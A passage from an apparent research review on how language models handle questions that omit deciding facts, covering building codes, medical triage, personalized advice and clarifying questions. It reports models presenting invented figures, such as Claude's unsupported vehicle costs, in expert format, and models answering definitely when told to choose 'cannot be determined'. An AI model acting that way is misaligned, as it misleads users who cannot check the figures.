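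The other facts can also determine whether the place matters, as they did for the railing. One open question describes a restaurant for about 80 patrons whose main exit door swings inward. Hong Kong requires the door to swing outward if it serves more than 30 people. The International Building Code has a similar rule that starts at 50. A model that assumed the American code would still get this question right, but it would be wrong about a restaurant for 40 patrons.

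The answer options also make some errors less likely. A model that assumes the wrong code can give that code's number when it writes its own answer, but it has to reconsider if that number isn't among the options. The questions kept every other fact about the case, such as the 80 patrons and the direction of the door, so k, as defined for the railing, was at most 1. A restaurant owner might leave those facts out and ask only whether a glass door is allowed. Experiments in other fields have also removed facts of that kind.

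The test could overstate the effect of naming the jurisdiction, because the fuller prompt also gave the title of the code. Somebody in Hong Kong would easily think to mention the city but might never have heard of the code.

### Written answers and what the marks mean

People who ask a chatbot about a door get a written answer, so the marks for the open questions are closer to what they would experience. These marks are also lower, between 57 and 66 out of 100.

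A mark of 66 doesn't mean that 66% of the answers were correct. Architects and fire engineers, who didn't know which model had written what, chose a description for each answer, and each description carried a fixed mark:

| Description | Mark |
|---|---|
| Correct, complete and in line with the code | 100 |
| Small inaccuracies or omissions that don't affect compliance | 90 |
| Cites a real clause that is irrelevant | 80 |
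| Leaves out critical information | 60 |
| Contains invented content | 30 |
| Fundamentally misunderstands the rule | 0 |

Qiu and colleagues report that most answers had one of the four faults at the bottom of the table, so the average of 66 can't have come from a model that was perfect two times in three and worthless the third time. It could have come from a model that nearly always left out something critical.

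Missing context can't be the main cause of these marks, because the prompts gave the jurisdiction and the code, the questions described the case, and two experts had accepted each question as valid. More likely, the models either hadn't learned the rule or applied it incorrectly. The marking may also account for some of the shortfall.

The markers agreed only moderately, with a score of about 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, even after Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed too sharply about the answers. Qiu and colleagues add that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret a provision in different ways, as with the American porch whose guard height depends on the official. The marks therefore cover the 68 questions with the most settled answers and leave out the 32 where an owner would have the most trouble finding out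 who was right.

Two other features probably lowered the marks. Some markers became more skeptical because they knew an AI had written the answers, though not which one. The prompt also asked for concise answers, and the researchers capped the length at 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words. An answer that left out critical information lost 40 marks, even if the model would have supplied it when asked a follow-up question. The models are also old by now, and their developers have replaced the commercial ones with stronger versions.

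The gap between clarity and accuracy is more worrying for novices, because restaurant owners can judge whether an answer is clear but not whether it is accurate. The experts also marked each answer for how clear and professional it was, and every model scored higher on clarity than on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest gap, with 79 for clarity and 66 for accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues also used software to score the open answers on four standard measures of how closely a text resembles a reference answer. None of the measures correlated significantly with the experts' marks for accuracy, but three correlated moderately with the marks for clarity.

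### Documents that look like an expert's

Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, found a similar gap in longer engineering documents. They started from planning documents that the US Defense Acquisition University wrote for teaching, about an imaginary robot vehicle that finds mines and attacks targets. They described the vehicle and its missions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, and asked each for 52 passages of the kind the documents contain. An algorithm then compared these passages with the originals on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude's best set scored 0.99.

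When analysts compared that set with the originals, they found three types of failure. The first was that Claude set requirements too early. The documents belong to a stage at which engineers describe what the users need, before deciding how the vehicle will meet those needs. In more than half of 35 passages of this type, Claude wrote firm requirements anyway. For the "environmental" attribute, the experts had written that the vehicle must comply with environmental law. Claude wrote that it must work between −20 and +60 degrees Celsius, and gave no reason for either number. The request was ambiguous, since "environmental" can refer to the vehicle's effect on its surroundings or to their effect on the vehicle. Topcu and colleagues accept that Claude's reading fits the Defense Department's usage.

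The second type was unsupported numbers. The experts set a maximum cost of $0.60 million per vehicle, but Claude put the maximum at $383 million. It then put the cost of owning the whole fleet at $25 million, less than a tenth of its own figure for one vehicle. The experts' figure for the fleet was $3.5 billion.

The third type was conditions that nobody had asked for. For logistics, the experts wanted the vehicle to be available more than 80% of the time. Claude wrote a requirement that it run for 96 hours without resupply, a figure that had no basis in the description.

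Missing context partly explains the price. The description contained no cost data, so an engineer couldn't have worked out $0.60 million from it either, but would probably have asked for a budget or declined to give a figure. Claude instead relied on a default assumption and presented the result in the proper format, including the fiscal year of the dollars. Claude needed no further facts to recognize that the two prices contradict each other, since a fleet can't cost less than one of its vehicles. However, the researchers sent each request separately, so Claude never had both prices at once.

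Topcu and colleagues suggest that novices would get generic answers because they would write vaguer prompts. They didn't test any novices, and their results only weakly support this explanation. Adding detail about a passage's content barely changed the similarity scores, which stayed close to zero. The scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.99 when the prompts specified how long each passage should be. The study also had only one set of documents for comparison, and newer models had replaced the ones it tested by the time it was published.

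### Roof permits with the code and the drawings fixed

Models have done much better when somebody else has chosen the code, the edition and the form of the answer. Nawari and Lawal (2026), in *An Agentic AI System for Roof Design Compliance*, built a system that uses two types of drawing to check roof designs against the 2023 Florida Building Code. They tested four language models in the system on 15 projects. For each project, the model labelled four aspects of the roof as compliant, non-compliant or requiring review. These were the framing, the sheathing (the boards under the covering), the connections that hold the roof down in wind, and the covering with its edges. An architect and a structural engineer who hadn't helped develop the system supplied the correct labels.

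GPT-5.4 scored 97%. It matched all 60 labels but lost 3 points because the wording of its explanations and citations sometimes differed from the reference. Mistral Small 3.1 matched 58 labels, GPT-5 matched 55 and GPT-4.1 nano matched 47.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because 45 of the 60 items were labelled "requires review" and the other 15 "compliant". A model that sent everything for review would have scored 75%. GPT-4.1 nano nearly did this, calling only two items compliant, and scored 78%.

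All 13 of its errors were compliant items that it had sent for review, and 12 of them were in framing, so at least 12 of the 15 compliant items were in framing. A rule that passed every framing item and sent everything else for review would therefore get at least 54 of the 60 labels (90%) right without using the drawings. GPT-5.4 beat that rule by at most six labels, and GPT-5 by at most one.

No drawing in the set had a confirmed violation, so the study can't show whether any of the models would catch one. GPT-5's five errors are a bad sign, because in each one it passed sheathing that the experts wanted someone to review.

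The sample prompt that Nawari and Lawal print also supplies much of what the model needs to avoid misapplied answers. It specifies the code, its edition and the wind standard that goes with it. It includes instructions to apply the stricter hurricane provisions in Miami-Dade and Broward counties, not to assume compliance when information is missing, and to list any site data that a requirement depends on. A homeowner who could write this prompt would already know most of what a novice leaves out.

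A separate part of the system extracts the facts about each roof from its drawings. Nawari and Lawal tested that part on its own, so the 97% doesn't include mistakes in reading the drawings. The better of their two methods for reading drawings missed about one element in eight. An association of roofing contractors funded the work.

The Hong Kong study didn't test GPT-5.4, and choosing one of three labels is easier than writing an answer for an expert to mark. The two studies therefore can't show how much of the difference between 66 and 97 comes from newer models and how much from the narrower task. The roof study does show that a recent model can apply one code to well-documented cases about as experts do, at least when the right answer is usually "have somebody check this".

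### Giving the model the code

A model can answer from the text of the code if that text is in the prompt. In retrieval, a search program looks for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. This can supply a rule that the model lacks or correct one that it would otherwise get wrong.

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit with SearchFireSafety, a test built on South Korea's fire rules. Korean statutes often leave the details to a decree, which may in turn leave them to a technical standard. For example, a floor may need equipment such as sprinklers if it is "windowless", meaning that its usable openings add up to no more than a thirtieth of its floor area. A different decree defines floor area, which is measured to the center lines of the walls. The test has 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each depend on two linked provisions like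 these.

| Model | No text: right answers | Both provisions: right answers | First provision only: answered "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 85% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 86% | 54% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65% | 84% | 43% |

Every model improved by about 20 points or more when the prompt included both provisions. The last column shows results for a version with only the first provision and an extra option for insufficient information. The prompt told the model to choose that option if the evidence fell short. The evidence always fell short, but HyperClovaX gave a definite answer more than half the time.

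Some of those definite answers were probably right, because the models could answer most of the questions from memory, and the test counts a correct answer from memory as a failure. But people who rely on the answer can't tell whether it came from the text or from memory. When Chae and colleagues trained two models further on legal text, both answered more questions correctly when given either no text or both provisions. Both also became less likely to respond that one provision wasn't enough. More training on law may therefore make a model worse at detecting missing information. But the test withholds part of the law, and models might behave differently when the missing information is a fact about the building.

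Finding the right provisions is also hard. Chae and colleagues collected 876 questions that people had sent to Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the officials' answers. Keyword search found 23% of the relevant provisions in its first ten results. Their best method, which follows citations from one provision to the next, found 55%. Korea reorganized its fire code in 2022, and according to Chae and colleagues, commercial search engines often still rank outdated pages first.

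Even perfect retrieval supplies only the rules, not the details of the user's case. For the question "How high must my deck railing be?", it could return the 36-inch rule, its conditions and California's amendment, but not the deck's height or the state it is in. Reading the conditions could help the model ask about them. But if the question doesn't name a place, the search program has to pick a code to search, and that builds in an assumption about location before the model has read anything.

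Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the building code itself. Aqib, Hamza and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six small open models on the National Building Code of Canada in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering*. Training on 991 questions and answers raised one model's score for matching the words of the reference answers from 0.33 to 0.52. The strongest model's score rose from 0.65 to 0.69. These scores measure resemblance, like the ones that had no significant correlation with expert marks in Hong Kong, so it isn't clear how many more of the answers were correct.

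The questions came from the text of the code, and their wording reflects it. One passage suggests that an owner with more than 50 parking spaces should provide one accessible space per 100, but only where no local regulation covers the matter. The paired question is about the requirements where local regulations don't apply. An owner would ask how many accessible spaces the parking lot needs, and would probably not know that a local regulation could replace the national figure. Such pairs train a model to answer questions that already contain the deciding fact.

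Systems that check whole designs avoid this problem by taking the facts from a digital model of the building. Such a system first has to turn the text of each rule into a program, and Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) worked on this step in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*. They trained a small model on Singapore's fire, drainage and sewerage rules to outline the program, including the names of its functions and the inputs each one takes. These inputs are close to a list of deciding facts. A chatbot could use such a list to decide what to ask, though Shi and colleagues built theirs for programmers. An architect's digital model can provide most of the inputs automatically, but a homeowner who types one sentence about a deck provides none of them.

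## Experiments that remove or add facts about the case

The Hong Kong fire test removed only the names of the city and its fire code. Other researchers removed much more, or started with incomplete questions and added what was missing. When the same model answers both versions of a question, any difference between the answers comes from the change in the question or from chance. These experiments are therefore the most direct evidence about missing context, although added words can also improve an answer for reasons unrelated to a deciding fact.

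### How common incomplete questions are

An early example is SituatedQA, which Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi published in 2021. They searched existing datasets for questions whose answers depend on when or where somebody asks. They then tested whether models could give the right answer for a stated time or place.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, looked for questions with any kind of missing information. The question in their title leaves out which championship, which year and how to measure wealth. They had a language model label 3,824 questions from four popular test sets, and it marked 16% to 53% of them as underspecified, depending on the set. These shares are rough, because the label also covers ambiguous questions and the model agreed with an expert on only 77% of a trial set.

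Huang and colleagues then had models rewrite the underspecified questions to fill the gaps. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on the rewritten questions in seven of eight comparisons. GPT-4o's score on one set of questions rose from 37% to 57%.

The rewriting models had access to the correct answers, so Huang and colleagues describe the gains as an upper bound. Some of the answer keys are also doubtful. One question is about who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". Gemini answered Wagner, who wrote "Here Comes the Bride", but the answer in the key is Mendelssohn. Rewriting that question to fit its key would raise the score without adding a fact that an asker had left out.

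People also ask chatbots for advice without giving relevant facts about themselves. For example, the answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person is pregnant. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,580 queries from five test sets in *Contextualized Evaluations*, a study from Ai2, an AI research institute. They classed 76% as open-ended and 18% as incomplete. Open-ended questions don't always lack a fact that would change the answer, so 18% is probably closer to the share of queries that do.

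Malaviya and colleagues wrote follow-up questions and possible answers for such queries and gave them to judges comparing two models' replies. This added context raised agreement among the judges by 3 to 10 percentage points and sometimes changed which model they preferred. In another condition, the judges saw the context but the models did not. There, the models' default replies best suited Western, high-income, young or middle-aged people with a basic understanding of the topic. That level suits novices, but a novice who is poor or elderly may get a reply suited to someone else.

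### The same advice for different people

Advice that suits one person may be unhelpful or even dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this danger. They asked professionals in health care and finance to invent clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.

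GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered health and money questions that contained no personal details. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for particular clients whose profiles it was given. The answers stayed the same, so any change in the score came from the added profiles.

GPT-5's health advice averaged 5.1 for safety for a generic user, which is "safe". With the profiles, it averaged 5.4 for clients with low vulnerability, 4.5 for medium and 3.0 for high, which is "somewhat unsafe". The pattern was similar for the other models and for finance. Scores for highly vulnerable clients dropped by 1.8 to 2.2 points in every case.

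One invented client is Aisha Thompson, a 17-year-old high-school student in Detroit. She lives with her single mother and two younger siblings, has one close friend and has no income of her own. She recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy, and what she sees online makes her feel worse about her body. The question was how someone could lose weight without going to a gym or paying for an expensive diet plan.

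The reply recommended losing half a pound to a pound a week by eating a bit less and moving a bit more. It told the reader to weigh themselves once or twice a week, measure their waist every two weeks and stop eating when 80% full. If nothing had changed after two or three weeks, it advised cutting another 150 to 200 calories a day or walking more. The final line suggested checking with a health professional in certain cases, including a history of disordered eating.

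The judge gave this type of answer a 5 for a generic user, but only a 2 or 3 for this client. Kempermann and colleagues explain that weighing and measuring can trigger a relapse in someone recovering from anorexia. This is a misapplied answer, since the plan is ordinary advice for most people who want to lose weight. The final line makes it a conditional answer too. Aisha could easily tell that the condition applied to her, but she would already have read the whole plan. Asking her one question about eating disorders first would have revealed the deciding fact.

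Their other published case is less convincing. A single father earns $18,000 a year from gig work, owes $3,500 on credit cards and receives a small inheritance. The reply suggests putting the money in a savings account while he decides what to do with it, but it would earn less there than he would pay in card interest. However, the next step is to pay off any debt with interest above about 7 or 8%, so he would clear the debt if he followed all the steps promptly.

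The size of the gap is also uncertain because the instructions allowed the judge to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with low vulnerability. Up to half of the two-point drop could therefore come from the instructions. The scores are only predictions of harm, and nobody compared them with scores from doctors or financial advisers.

Kempermann and colleagues then tested whether the problem would disappear if users described themselves. They added one, three or five details from the client's profile to each question. In one version, they chose the details that professionals ranked as most relevant. In the other, they chose the details that regular users of language models said they would be most likely to mention.

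Five relevant details reduced the gap for highly vulnerable clients from about 1.8 points to 0.8 in finance, and from more than 2 points to about 1.4 in health. The users' choices worked about as well, because the two groups mostly picked the same details. This suggests that novices can recognise which facts matter, but the users were ranking a list of 14 details that somebody had already written, and thinking of a relevant fact is harder than recognising it. They also ranked age above health for questions about weight, so someone like Aisha who volunteered a single detail would say that she was 17.

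Professionals don't always agree about what matters either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their rankings scored 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for drinking and other high-risk habits.

It isn't clear why the rest of the gap remained. The models still lacked most of the profile, but the judge might also still have scored advice to vulnerable clients lower, even if the advice was perfect. Giving the models the full profile would have shown how much of the gap was due to missing context.

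### Research questions with the details removed

Scoring answers against a list of points that a good answer should contain leaves less to the judge's opinion. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used such lists and reference answers to score deep research agents, which are models that search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations.

Wen and colleagues first studied what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used an agent for two weeks and reworded their questions until they were satisfied with its report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of these first questions, 45% lacked a limit such as a time, place or population, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The researchers asked about their own research, so novices would probably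 leave out more.

GPT-5.4 mini then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three test sets, and the researchers checked its rewrites. Three agents answered both versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every report against the original question. These are the average scores on the largest set:

| Agent | Complete question | Limits removed | Technical terms made generic | All details removed |
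|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79% | 62% | 57% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61% | 47% | 45% | 22% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84% | 68% | 62% | 33% |

The columns cover somewhat different questions because not every question had every kind of detail. On the other two sets, removing all the details lowered the agents' scores by between a quarter and a half. Removing only preferences usually did little harm.

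When the questions had lost all their details, 69% of the documents that GPT-5.4 cited supported its claims, compared with 71% when the questions were complete. A reader who checked the sources would therefore have had little more reason to doubt the answers to the questions without details. Similarly, a homeowner in Sacramento who looks up the 36-inch rule can find it in the model code.

One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how methotrexate works in eczema left the score at 1.0, so the severity wasn't a deciding fact for that question.

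The agents' default assumptions seem to have entered the reports through their searches. When details were missing, fewer of the search terms came from the user's question. More of them were absent from the question, earlier searches and every document the agent had found, so they probably came from what the model had learned in training. The agents also moved between topics more and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents, but couldn't learn from them which patients the user had in mind.

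Few of the agents asked the user anything, and most gave no sign of noticing that something was missing. Some stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more points than those without one.

This doesn't mean that stating an assumption makes a report worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents detect large gaps more readily than small ones. If so, these questions were harder to begin with. A stated assumption can also be wrong. When "a fungus" replaced the name of a species that traps worms, DR Tulu wrote that it would cover two possible meanings. Its report discussed other worm-trapping fungi and the structure of mushrooms, and scored 0.25 instead of 0.75.

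The main benefit of a stated assumption is that the user can correct it, and a score for a single report can't measure that. A better test would have the same agent answer the same question with and without stating its assumption, and then let the user reply.

The last column of the table probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary users. GPT-5.4 mini was told to remove all the important details, and no agent could have guessed the species from "a fungus". Only 21% of the junior researchers' incomplete questions lacked more than one kind of information, so the two middle columns are closer to what people do. In those columns, the agents lost about a fifth to a quarter of their score.

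### Emergencies with and without measurements

In medicine, the missing facts may be measurements that the patient hasn't taken. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%). The answers came from four cases, each in 16 versions. The prompt required the model to choose one of four lettered options, from staying at home to going to the emergency room, even if it would normally ask a question.

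In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on 60 of the study's cases and varied the format. The cases came in pairs, one version with data such as vital signs or laboratory results and the other with only the symptoms and history.

| Format | Correct urgency, with measurements | Correct urgency, symptoms and history only |
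|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 86.7% | 76.9% |
| Message in a patient's words, written answer | 84.7% | 72.6% |

The models did 10 to 12 points worse without the measurements. Most of the additional errors in the written answers were dangerous because the advice wasn't urgent enough. Judgments of this kind rose from 34 to 103 out of 720, while judgments that the advice was too urgent rose from 76 to 94.

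The original study's answer key may account for part of the difference. The study removed the measurements but kept the same correct answer, although the best advice can change when less is known. In one case, a man with type 1 diabetes has thirst, nausea and blood results that point to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. The shorter version leaves out his glucose reading, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues think a patient with type 1 diabetes would have available.

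The format had a large effect on answers about the four emergencies. With the original prompt, 17% of the answers weren't urgent enough. This rose to 50%, close to the original headline figure, when the models wrote freely in reply to a patient's message. It was 21% when they had to answer the same message by choosing a letter.

All the written answers counted as not urgent enough had been recorded as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". When the diabetic man's case included no test results, the models typically told him to check his glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency room if the readings were high or he couldn't check them. The judges, two other language models, were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, and they often recorded this advice as the less urgent 24–48 hour option.

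About 60% of all written answers were conditional in this way. Such an answer could be good advice for a patient with a meter, who can find the deciding fact in minutes. It could also fail if he misreads the result or decides to wait, and single replies can't show which would happen.

A written answer can also score better than a letter. In a smaller experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a different description of an asthma attack. Three of five models chose emergency care in 0 to 24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, but recommended it every time when they answered in their own words. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation fixes triage errors, but the authors withdrew that claim after the larger experiment. Since format can raise or lower scores, comparing cases with and without measurements in the same format is more informative than any single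 error rate.

### Errors that remain when the question is complete

Adding facts to real questions also shows how many errors are not caused by missing context. For *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), Choi, Son and colleagues collected 653 questions with photographs from Korean online communities. In one, a dog had torn a strip off the bottom of a wall, and its owner asked where to buy a replacement. A good answer had to identify the strip as a wooden skirting board.

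GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to spell out what the user had left to the picture, and people checked the results. Choi and colleagues then tested GPT-5 on both versions, with and without web search:

| Question | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.0% | 55.6% |
| Rewritten | 57.6% | 59.7% |

Rewriting the question helped more than searching the web, but it recovered less than a fifth of the points that GPT-5 had missed. Rewriting and searching together recovered less than a quarter. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, gained far more from rewriting, going from 21% to 43%. In a trial with 100 English questions, four models gained between 3 and 7 points.

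The low scores don't represent everyday questions, because Choi and colleagues had dropped questions that older models answered well. The gain from rewriting also has two causes, since the rewrites made questions more explicit but often added knowledge of a kind that novices often lack. The photograph already showed the thing the user was asking about, and the rewrite often added its name. For example, a question about "those 3 baby dragons" became one that named the video game and the quest. The dog's owner could photograph the strip but may not have known what to search for.

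*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this problem by using 450 questions about online privacy, safety and security that were chosen because they already contained enough context for a single reply. Eighteen models scored 82% on average, but one answer in ten scored below 65%. Missing context is unlikely to explain most of those poor answers.

### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

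A model that gets a complete question wrong may still have the knowledge needed to answer it. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, looked for this failure by giving models the patent descriptions of two similar inventions and asking whether the inventions were the same. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrongly answered yes for about 70% of the pairs.

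Wu and colleagues then asked the model what background knowledge would help, and had it write six questions about each patent. Adding the questions alone reduced the errors slightly, and adding the model's own answers reduced them much more. Answers based on scientific papers reduced the errors further, but by a smaller amount than the model's own answers had. Since the model's own answers contained nothing from outside the model, it had apparently failed to use knowledge it already had.

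The correct answer was "different" for every pair, so anything that made the model more likely to say "different" would have raised its score, even if it understood the patents no better. Some models did lean towards one answer. Mistral 7B, for example, tended to say yes both when asked if the patents were the same and when asked if they were different. Wu and colleagues found that the larger Llama models did well without help, so the result may not apply to current models.

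The small benefit from unanswered questions affects how to interpret the other experiments in which researchers added facts, because extra words may help by reminding a model what to consider, even if they don't supply a deciding fact. Naming the Hong Kong fire code could have helped in this way. Researchers could check for this by adding irrelevant details of the same length. If "the boards are cedar" improved answers about guard height as much as "the house is in Sacramento" did, the missing location wasn't the problem.

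### Familiar answers that override a changed detail

Sometimes a model has the deciding fact and still gives the answer to a more familiar question. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, discuss this as "overshadowing". Their explanation is that people have written so much about some standard problems that the model gives the usual answer even when a changed detail makes it absurd.

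They take two examples from the writer Nikhil Anand. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a live cat is in a box with a radioactive source that may trigger its death. Anand told GPT-4o that a dead cat went into the box, and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%. He also changed the puzzle in which a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage. His version had only the farmer and the goat, but GPT-4o still had the farmer going back and forth.

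In April 2025, Collins and Thorne tested 20 models on a version of the Monty Hall problem set after an apocalypse. In the problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, two of which contain goats and one a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining box. The first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins the car two times in three. All 20 models advised switching, whereas the ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne analysed all considered that a goat might be worth more than a car after an apocalypse.

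The dead cat question is better evidence of overshadowing than the apocalypse question, because the only fact needed to answer it, that the cat is dead, is in the question. The apocalypse question leaves out which prize the contestant wants, so the models may have made the usual assumption. The comparison with people is also weak. Collins and Thorne had just explained the original problem to them, which may have drawn attention to the new detail. They also excluded four of the 14 replies, two of them because the replies gave no reasons.

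These failures can disappear in later versions of a model. In 2023, ChatGPT gave the standard Monty Hall answer even when the doors were made of glass, but later versions took into account that the contestant could see the car. Collins and Thorne think that models improve on such puzzles because people write about them or developers add corrections, not because the models reason better. They didn't run an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. Their examples show that overshadowing happens, but don't measure how often it affects current models or answers to professional questions.

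This could affect the railing question, because 36 inches is the figure in the model building code and in many guides based on it. If a language model that has learned California's rule still answers 36 inches when a long message mentions Sacramento, the cause could be either the familiar number or the length of the message. Asking only "How high must my deck railing be in Sacramento?" would help tell them apart, since a repeated answer of 36 inches would mean the long message wasn't the cause.

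## Experiments on whether models ask for what is missing

A novice can leave out a deciding fact without harm if the model recognizes the gap and asks about it. For the question "How high must my deck railing be?", the model has to recognize that the question is incomplete, identify what it needs (the deck's height above the ground, the type of building and its location), ask for those facts before answering, and stop asking once the replies settle the railing height. A model can have one of these abilities and lack the others. For example, a model that ends every answer with "check your local code" has recognized that something may be missing, but it doesn't ask where the house is.

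### Noticing a gap and knowing what would fill it

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports the most detailed measurements. In its logic problems, a model receives rules and known facts and has to decide whether a further statement is true. The researchers withheld between one and four of the facts needed to decide. They tested separately whether models could say how many facts were missing, name them, and obtain them by asking one question at a time.

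The models were much better at detecting that facts were missing than at counting how many. When asked to choose the number of missing facts, from none to four, they chose "none" for only 0.6% of the incomplete problems. When two facts were missing, fewer than half of their answers were right, and they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

Naming the missing facts was even harder. No model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many facts to pick helped only a little. Some problems have several sets that would work. The researchers accepted only one set per problem, but they report that their conclusions don't depend on which one they chose.

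When the researchers supplied the missing facts, the models answered the logic problems correctly. The prompt contained all the rules and the models could apply them, so their failures came from not identifying what to ask. A chatbot given the railing question has a harder task because it must also recall the rules. But its training data probably includes many pages about decks that mention local codes, whereas nobody has written about the invented rules in a logic puzzle.

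The researchers read the reasoning that models wrote before asking their first question. General statements such as "I need more information" had almost no relation to whether the model later obtained enough information. Models did better when their reasoning mentioned the particular facts that were missing, even if they asked about something else first.

Final answers are a poor measure of these abilities because a model can guess. In one check, a mid-sized open model answered multiple-choice medical questions using only the patient's opening information, without being allowed to ask anything. It chose correctly 58% to 69% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full case. In the main tests, the researchers made guessing less useful by running each problem with every answer that the known facts allowed.

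### Stopping too early

Models that underestimate how much is missing also tend to stop asking too soon. For 12 of 14 models, conversations with a poor first question but a good second one ended with enough information nearly as often as those with a good first question, within five percentage points. Persistence mattered more as the number of missing facts grew, and models that asked more questions were then much more likely to obtain enough information.

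Asking questions one at a time usually worked better than asking the same number all at once, probably because a model can use each reply to choose its next question. But when models could ask only one question per turn on some arithmetic problems, many asked too few and guessed the answer.

The order of the questions can matter too. In problems built from medical decision trees, for example, a doctor needs to know whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing the next examination. Models reached the right conclusion more often when they asked in the right order, even among conversations in which they eventually got every necessary fact. Models still made mistakes when the prompt included the decision trees word for word.

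A model also has to use the replies it gets. The researchers gave several models the same finished game of 20 Questions, and the stronger ones identified the hidden object more often from identical questions and answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in ordinary dialogue. It tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity and makes the model ask when something seems to be missing. The detector's success rates were within 0.08 of those of a detector given the right answer for each turn. Yet across four models it did not reliably beat letting the model respond as usual. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining problem is in how models use a clarification.

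### When nobody mentions missing information

Asking a model "How many facts are missing?" tells it to look for a gap. People who use chatbots rarely ask this, because they don't know there is a gap. The 0.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would notice one unprompted. It also covers only incomplete problems, so a model that always reported a gap would get a perfect score.

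The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested mostly missed the gaps in their questions, but their instructions included no such hint. Their task was also longer and less tidy than a logic puzzle, so the hint can't explain the whole difference.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared the two situations more directly by using the same questions for both. They took 1,000 questions from a set based on Google searches. Human annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous, such as "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which has different answers in the United States and Britain. That question is underspecified, in the terms used for the railing. Ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous, and separately answered it.

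Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time when asked to respond. The models that asked clarifying questions most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

The gap is real but probably smaller than measured. Most models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so part of their success at spotting ambiguity came from calling too many questions ambiguous. The judging prompt encouraged doubt, and the prompt for the other half of the test asked for a direct answer, which may have discouraged models from asking questions. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old by the time the study appeared.

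Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant passages from Wikipedia. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked even fewer clarifying questions. The models seem to have treated the passages as a sign that the question had an answer. If chatbots with web search behave the same way, finding the 36-inch rule in an official code could make them less likely to ask where the house is.

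### Asking too much and too little

Newer models ask far more often when they have an obvious way to do so. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, removed one or two pieces of information from long tasks, such as fixing software or looking things up with several online tools, and kept 285 incomplete versions. Agents tried each version with and without a tool to question a simulated user who knew what was missing.

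The table shows the results for 100 tasks that involve online tools. An agent succeeds on a task if at least one of its three attempts does. When given the complete instructions, every agent in the table succeeded on at least 87% of the tasks, partly because the researchers had picked tasks that some of these models could do.

| Agent | Attempts in which it asked | Success, no questions possible | Success, questions possible |
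|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

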